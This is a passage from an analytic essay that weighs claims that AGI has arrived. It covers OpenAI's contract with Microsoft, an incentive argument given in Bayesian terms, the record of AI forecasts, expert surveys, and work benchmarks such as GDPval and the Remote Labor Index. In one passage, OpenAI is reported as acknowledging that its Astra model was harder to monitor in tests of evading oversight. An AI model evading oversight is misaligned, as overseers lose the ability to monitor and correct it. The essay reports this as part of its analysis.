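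On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, a rival of Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, published by Microsoft, that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They also confirmed that OpenAI had to share revenue from its partnerships with other cloud providers. The more OpenAI earned through Amazon, the more it could therefore save by having AGI verified.

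Two months later, new terms removed that incentive. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not cut short, while OpenAI gained a limit on those payments and the freedom to sell elsewhere, neither of which required AGI any longer. OpenAI used that freedom in September, when it offered Astra through Amazon's cloud as well as Azure.

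Brockman's declaration came four months after the clause ended, so it could not have saved OpenAI any money under the contract, which removes the most obvious motive for a false claim. But the April agreement also removed the only formal check, so nobody had the job of ruling on Brockman's claim in September that "we're there". In March, a panel would have had to examine a declaration before it took effect, and Microsoft would have had a reason to contest it.

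### The argument from interest

People who declare AGI can still profit in other ways, and many critics discount what they say for that reason. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people declaring AGI profit if others believe them.
2. The prospect of profit makes people likelier to declare AGI when it does not exist.
3. A statement that someone might well make even if it were false is weak evidence that it is true.
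4. A declaration of AGI by someone who profits from it is therefore weak evidence of AGI.

The first premise is easiest to support in Huang's case. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion in August, $89 billion of it from data centres, according to 许's article *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！OpenAI Astra背后是英伟达* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If customers believe that AGI has arrived and runs on Nvidia's chips, they have a reason to buy more of them. Brockman was launching a product whose first customers were businesses. Siegler thinks that AGI has become a marketing term and sees no downside for OpenAI in using it that way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. But there may be some downside, since claiming to have built AGI invites closer regulation and gives critics an easy target when the product fails at something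 simple.

The second premise depends on what happens to people who make false claims. An executive who overstates a company's revenue risks prosecution, because auditors can check the figure. Nobody can check a declaration of AGI that comes without a definition, so the fear of exposure does little to discourage one. 许 reports that Gary Marcus similarly objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and thought Huang was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate will. The premise can hold even when the claim is sincere, because someone who has worked towards a goal for a decade, and whose wealth depends on reaching it, may sincerely think they have reached it sooner than an outsider would.

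The third premise is about probability, and here it helps to use numbers.

### How far a declaration should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Let $A$ be the claim that AGI exists, under some fixed definition, and let $D$ be a declaration that it does. In terms of odds, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(\text{not } A \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid \text{not } A)}$$

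The first fraction on the right is the odds before the declaration. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the declaration is if AGI exists than if it doesn't.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI exists, which is odds of 1 to 9. A company with a product to sell then declares AGI. If the reader thinks such a company is twice as likely to do this when AGI exists as when it doesn't, the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If the declaration instead comes from a disinterested tester, who is 18 times as likely to make it when AGI exists as when it doesn't, the odds become 18 to 9, a probability of about 67%.

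We can see where the difference comes from by imagining 1,000 situations like the reader's, with AGI present in 100 of them. The rates in the table are invented to produce the two ratios.

| | Company with a product | Disinterested tester |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations in the 100 cases with AGI | 80 | 90 |
| Declarations in the 900 cases without AGI | 360 | 45 |
| All declarations | 440 | 135 |
| Share of declarations that are true | 18% | 67% |

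The company and the tester are about equally good at announcing real AGI. They differ almost entirely in their false declarations, with 360 for the company and 45 for the tester. Even a company that always announced real AGI would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 if it also announced AGI in half of the cases without it. The company's declaration is still some evidence, since it raises the reader's belief from 10% to 18%. The company's interest in declaring AGI therefore doesn't show that its declaration is worthless, let alone false.

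A second declaration may add little evidence to the first. If Brockman's and Huang's declarations were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, they would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the probability to about 31%. But Huang was responding to OpenAI's launch. If he would have congratulated a major customer in much the same words whether or not AGI existed, his post adds almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 18%.

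The same rule applies to people who decline to declare AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, which tested Astra independently, wrote that the model represents meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize holds that no score on its test could prove AGI, so it would probably have declined in either case, and its refusal is little evidence about whether Astra is AGI. A refusal by the tester in the table would be much stronger evidence. It would lower the reader's belief to about 1%, because that tester stays silent in 10 of the cases with AGI and 855 of those without it.

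Nobody has measured how often companies declare AGI falsely, so a reader has to estimate the likelihood ratio. The starting figure of 10% is also meaningless until the reader picks a definition of AGI. Someone who counts the models of 2023 as AGI, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do, would start close to 100%, while someone who thinks AGI must do most paid work, including physical work, might start below 1%. Since neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a listener can't tell which of these estimates their statements should change.

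### AGI as promotion

Some critics extend the concern about vested interests from particular announcements to the whole idea of AGI. They think talk of AGI attracts money and political favour whether or not anyone ever builds it.

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly in ways that suit the finances of the people who say they are building it. The $100 billion threshold they cite is a clear example. The charter's definition fits their account less well, because OpenAI published it in April 2018, more than a year before its agreement with Microsoft, and it later became a source of uncertainty in that agreement. Hanna and Bender also argue that grand, vague promises help executives avoid accountability for the private and public money they spend. They connect such promises to limits on regulation, including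 a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed as part of a funding bill. They advise asking what social or political problem a person promoting AGI wants to cover up, which is reasonable when judging a budget or a bill but doesn't help us judge what a model can do.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has dismissed the climate damage from data centres by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. Once a listener accepts this reasoning, almost any present harm looks small. The institute also sees a commercial function in the claim that AGI is always about to arrive, since it keeps investors paying for more computing power, which benefits the few companies that already control most of it.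 As a precedent, it cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The US government spent a billion dollars on the initiative, seeking general advances in AI, and it failed even on its own terms. The case is a warning about how governments come to fund such promises, though we can't infer from it whether the current one will fail.

More controversially, the institute argues that warnings about AI destroying humanity also help the industry, because they portray flawed products as all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. This may be true of some warnings, but it is hard to test as a general theory. If both promises and warnings count as promotion, nothing a company says about powerful AI could be evidence against the theory. It would be better to check whether a particular warning was followed by new investment, new regulation or neither.

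Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, coined the term "deep hype" for promotion of this kind. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and usually soon fades into disappointment. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* defines deep hype as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, set in a future so indefinite that hardly anyone can check the promises now. This allows attention and investment to continue for much longer. Uncertainty about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will make money sustains the hype. These would be weaknesses in an ordinary business, but venture capital funds back unprofitable companies in the hope that a few will earn enormous returns, so a huge, vague promise suits them well. Belsunces points to OpenAI's April 2025 funding round, which raised up to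 $40 billion, with AGI research as an explicit aim.

Deep hype explains claims that AGI is imminent better than claims that it has arrived. Nobody can check a promise about an indefinite future, but Astra is on sale, and a customer who hears that it is AGI can test it on a week's work. Anyone who declares that AGI has arrived can therefore be checked, unless they leave AGI undefined, as Brockman and Huang did, or start promising something else. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, was already making a further promise in January 2025, when he told a White House press conference that AGI was coming very soon and that artificial superintelligence would follow. The paper interprets selected statements by AGI's promoters and doesn't compare companies that talk about AGI with similar companies that don't, so we can't tell from it how much of the money came from the hype and how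 much from the products.

### Objections

The most basic objection to doubting AGI claims because of who profits from them is that a motive does not make a claim false. Nvidia would profit if people believed AGI had arrived, but it also profits when AI is useful enough for customers to want more chips, so its revenue is consistent with both an exaggerated claim and a true one. A financial interest is still a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it has no bearing on evidence that others can examine, such as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize obtained itself.

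Insiders may know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI had an internal model stronger than Astra when Brockman spoke, and its work on the Navier–Stokes problem became public only afterwards. If Axios is right that Brockman's belief was about OpenAI rather than Astra alone, he may have had that model in mind. Such private knowledge would make his statement better evidence than the table assumes, but only if he is less likely to declare AGI when the hidden system falls short. It would help much less with a claim about Astra, which outsiders can test themselves. Huang's post gave figures for chips in use and on the way, but mentioned no unreleased model. Companies can also let outsiders examine what they keep private. An expert panel like the one OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to in 2025 could have inspected an internal model without the public seeing it.

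AI companies also make some statements that run against their interests, which is hard to explain if everything they say is promotion. When OpenAI launched Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline in monitorability serious. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

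Other cases are less clear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each further step. A limit would restrict what OpenAI could build and sell, but it would also restrict its rivals, and the proposal implies that OpenAI's technology is powerful enough to need limiting, which is the kind of advertisement the AI Now Institute has in mind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, seems to have had less to gain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Coxon was leaving the industry because he feared companies were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control. He thought AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. Giving up his career makes it less likely that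 he was insincere, but he could still be wrong, and his forecast was about losing control of AI rather than whether any existing system is AGI.

Critics have interests of their own. *The Myth of AGI* ends with a recommended reading list that includes Hanna and Bender's book, *The AI Con*. Marcus has a public bet at stake. An academic who coins a term such as "deep hype" benefits if others adopt it. These interests are tiny beside Nvidia's revenue, but a book or a reputation may matter as much to a critic as a quarter's sales do to an executive. We learn as little from a critic who would reject any declaration of AGI as from a company that would declare it regardless, because both statements have a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the table's terms.

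A speaker's interest matters less when others can assess the argument for themselves. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", at what, and using which tools. Those questions would be just as good coming from a competitor. Her conclusion is weaker. She told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without an adequate definition, it is as hard to support the claim that Astra isn't AGI as the claim that it is. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, made a claim that is easier to check. He said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to the model can look for one, although a single failure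 would show only that Astra doesn't meet definitions that require AGI to match people at everything.

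## The record of forecasts and of doubts

Many of the people who wrongly predicted human-level AI were academics with no product to launch, so a financial motive can't explain all of their errors. Critics argue more simply that able people close to the research have been predicting for about seventy years that machines would soon match the human mind, and that each predicted date has passed without it happening. They say today's forecasters are in much the same position, so their claims should also be treated with skepticism. This inductive argument appeals to readers who can't judge the technology for themselves, because it requires no view about how language models work. It does require an accurate account of the old predictions and a fair assessment of the doubters' own record.

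### Simon, Minsky and Hinton

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years if the rules let it compete. By 1965 Simon expected machines to be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects dated forecasts, marks both as wrong. No computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, 29 years after the deadline, and in 1985 no machine could do anything close to all human work.

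Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved." People usually quote only this part of the sentence. In the rest, he predicted that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, which makes it harder to defend him by pointing to the vague word "substantially".

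Minsky's most famous prediction has the weakest source. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", among other things, as quoted in Scientific American. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Simon's 1965 prediction is better evidence for the inductive argument because he published it in his own book.

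Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The profession has since grown, and in 2025 American hospitals offered more radiology training posts than ever. Hinton was wrong partly because radiologists do more than read scans. They also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses, so hospitals could still need them even if a program read scans better than they do.

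These examples are famous because they failed, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts successes. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were Hinton's prediction, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. However, the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, and people who want attention tend to make bold ones.

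In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Both groups most often predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. A forecast in that range is near enough to interest an audience, but nobody will be able to check it for years.

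The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it sounds, because in 2012 only predictions with dates before 2012 could already have failed. The failures were therefore bound to include the boldest forecasts, while a forecast of 2040 could not yet be judged. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in a distant century. The study is good evidence that experts had no reliable method for predicting when AGI would arrive, but much weaker evidence that AGI was far away, because a person with no method can be wrong in either direction.

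### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys also reach researchers who would never have published a date. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Assuming science continued undisrupted, the researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date for all *occupations* becoming fully automatable was much later, at 2116 in the survey's published version.

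The two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to take over every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year difference, since both questions were about what machines could do rather than what employers would choose. The dates were also unstable. In the 2022 edition, which had 738 respondents, the 50% date for all tasks was 13 years later.

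*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work on it. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found them mostly similar, but that can't correct for any such bias in who becomes an AI researcher.

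The figure that doubters quote most comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76% of 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The title goes further than the survey question supports, because a researcher could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea within two years. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also unclear. Since the survey, developers have relied much more on training models to reason at length, which a respondent could call either a continuation of scaling or something new.

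Both surveys are now out of date. The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a system on sale must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

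The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Press summaries tend to leave out this condition. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is only a rough guide because the figures are medians across many people. This timeline is later than almost any that company leaders give, but a one-in-five chance within 13 years still makes such a system a realistic possibility.

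The same round also gave reason to doubt the panel's accuracy. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Most of the progress the experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

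### Predictions that AI would fail

Doubters have also made predictions that turned out to be wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, though it could only play chess. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

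The largest recent forecasting error was about mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes how AI Impacts, which runs the survey of Grace and colleagues, questioned a new group of researchers in 2024. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, until about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate.

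Other forecasters did better but were still far off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Part of the difference from 2054 may again come from wording, since "substantially help" makes the event easier to achieve. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. Eric Schmidt foresaw the advance in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

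Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have worked well. Todd's own forecast for the top FrontierMath score was 32% by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. The best model reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. These results favor Todd's March 2025 argument that AGI was quite possible by 2030, but he also reports his own misses, including giving a 7% chance to a result like the Navier–Stokes solution by the end of 2027.

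Forecasts made a year ahead look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a computer-use test, and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasters predicted 2025 benchmark scores fairly well, but their predictions were too low on all three tests, and the errors grew in 2026.

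The doubters have a much better record on the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Three of the four misses in the AI Forecast Ledger also concern work, namely those about radiologists, programmers and agents in the workforce. Revenue is the exception, as superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two had reached $100 billion by July.

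### What forecasters expect now

Several forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, chiefly because of a METR investigation into whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

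Outsiders can't fully check these estimates. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responded within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two events in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The second, the only one close to AGI as most people define it, is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. They give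 it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They calculate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is roughly what METR's two figures imply, since a doubling of which AI explains 80% gives $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. The same sum with METR's lower figure for all companies gives $1.4^{0.8} \approx 1.31$, which would be a much smaller surprise. The group then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

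| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

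The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use information about the same company and the last takes METR's estimate as given. Lifland and colleagues also disclose that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Readers should therefore be cautious about the fastest estimate in the table, which comes from a model that had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues admit this and look for the cause, but they had not found a firm answer when they published.

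Their earlier dates have moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an explosive rise to superintelligence in 2027, the year they thought most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. According to FutureSearch (2026), which had worked on the original forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms the best company engineers moved later during 2025, to 2029, and Eli Lifland's moved to about 2032. Marcus treated the change as a vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, full automation of coding, back from late 2029 to mid-2028.

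The group's dates barely changed in August, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* why they no longer wanted to rely on METR's time horizons alone. Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers, and experts disagree about whether the trend in time horizons will steepen. Either uncertainty can shift the predicted date by years.

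Revising a forecast is not a fault in itself, and this group has a better record than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to 75%. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like "frighteningly accurate". Still, the group's forecast has moved by two years within eighteen months and could easily move that much again.

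Even some people who take fast progress seriously think the November revision went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks much of the shift was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not significantly sped up, which is another reason not to generalise from Anthropic.

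Other forecasters name different events and offer less evidence. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) links such shorter timelines to AI speeding up research, which could become a runaway loop. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a demanding test of whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His statement that he is "updating nearer and nearer" describes his changing view but includes nothing an outsider could check.

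Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar, so both men's forecasts could prove right while they still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. In a blog post at the end of 2011, Legg gave 2028 as the mean of his estimate for human-level AI. His date has stayed much the same since then, whereas the inductive argument would lead us to expect it to recede by a year every year.

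Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ended its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report grades its own predictions every year but gives no definition by which to grade this one. Of the previous year's ten predictions, two came true, five partly came true and three did not.

### How large should the discount be?

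We can put a rough number on what past failure shows by itself. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has never happened, using only the number of attempts. After $n$ years without success, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is:

$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

If we count 70 years of AI research up to 2026 and accept that none has produced AGI, the formula gives a chance of about 1.4% for next year and 12% for the next ten years. These figures are far from settling whether AGI will arrive soon. Each further year without AGI would lower them only slightly.

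The formula also leaves out almost all the relevant evidence, including how far AI has progressed. It would give the same 12% if AI had made no progress since 1956 or if it had just solved a Millennium problem. Simon extrapolated to all human work from a few programs that proved simple theorems and played weak chess. Forecasters today have measured trends over several years and systems that already do part of the job. They may still be wrong about the remaining part, but the failure of Simon's extrapolation is weak evidence about theirs. The inductive argument works best against a claim backed only by the speaker's confidence, such as "AGI 2027", because the record of confident speakers is then the only evidence available. It works less well against the METR assessment, which has other evidence behind it.

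Doubters who count Simon's error against every prediction of AGI should also count the 2054 estimate for mathematics against every prediction of a long wait. Recent errors are probably more informative than old ones because they concern the present technology, and forecasts of what AI can do have lately been too low more often than too high. A general presumption against fast progress in AI would have produced poor forecasts since 2024.

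People who predicted that AI would replace a profession or transform the workforce by a given year have mostly been wrong, even when the software improved as fast as they expected. It is therefore reasonable to discount a forecast about radiologists' jobs more heavily than one about a radiology benchmark. Likewise, it is reasonable to discount a forecast of AGI more heavily if it defines AGI by economically valuable work than if it uses test performance.

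Past forecasts have been both too early and too late, so the record supports a wide range of dates for AGI rather than a presumption against early ones. Simon and Newell's forecast for chess was 29 years too early, and the forecast for mathematics by researchers surveyed in 2024 was 28 years too late. Both errors are larger than the 23-year gap between the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 and the LEAP experts' date of 2050.

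## From test scores to dependable work

Forecasters have recently underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated what it would do in workplaces. Both errors would make sense if tests measure only part of what employers pay for. A law firm can learn a good deal from a graduate's exam mark because it can assume the graduate will ask what a client wants, remember last week's meeting and notice a missing page. A model can earn the same mark without being able to do any of these things, so the exam has less construct validity for the model than for the graduate.

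### What the tests leave out

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, comes closer to paid work than an exam does. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience build 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and typically produce a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Other experts from the same occupation then compared unlabeled work from a model and from the professional. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in February 2026, at 74%.

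A score of 74% doesn't mean the model could do 74% of these jobs, because each prompt sets out the full context of the task, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. One GDPval task is to write a quote for a prospective customer of a medical equipment maker, using a price list that comes with the request. On the job, the account manager might first have to discover that the customer had asked for the wrong product. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, the models did worse work. The researchers also left out tasks that need proprietary software, communication with other people or much tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use without writing it down, such as knowing which customer expects a phone call before bad news.

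Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, expect AI systems that score highly on such tests to change jobs without eliminating them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning and delegating them and checking the results, as programmers already do.

Tests that use one prompt and one answer also can't show whether a model learns on the job. A new employee who formats the first quote badly will usually get it right by the tenth. GPT-5 and Astra both lacked the lasting memory needed to improve this way, though saved notes can partly compensate if the model records the right things.

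At Epoch, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement or required them to pick up a pattern from examples. When given many samples of Epoch's graphic style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart crammed with information where a staff designer made a simple one. The researchers would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the test if a colleague had submitted it. However, they had excluded basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The leading models' average of 65% therefore leaves out a clear success, and it could rise a long way before models do another task well enough for Epoch to hand it over.

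Some of the remaining gaps are hard to test. In Mollick's experience, the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities no longer come from simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that people had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

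In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the possible $143,991, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of all the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, and some submissions had more than one of these problems. For example, one submission was an eight-second video for a brief that asked for eight minutes.

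| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The speed of this rise surprised people who knew the index well. In June 2026 Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, the data company that built the index with the Center for AI Safety, said that reliability was the bottleneck and that she did not expect agents to improve quickly, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). Weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate nearly four times the previous record. The latest figure, 41.3%, comes from Anthropic. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, lists it with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for Astra, and estimates that the best rate has doubled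 about every three months. That pace can't last, because two more doublings would take the rate past 100%.

Part of the rise came from giving the agents more time and better tools. The first agents had an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham, so 2.5% probably understates what the models of 2025 could do. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. But Scale AI and the Center had already extended the time limit and added software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. Most of the later improvement therefore probably came from better models and the second agent.

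The index covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so an agent could score 100% and still do badly as a tutor or project manager. The set of projects also stays fixed while the market changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that clients are combining skills in new ways and that projects involving AI have larger budgets.

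### Errors over a long task

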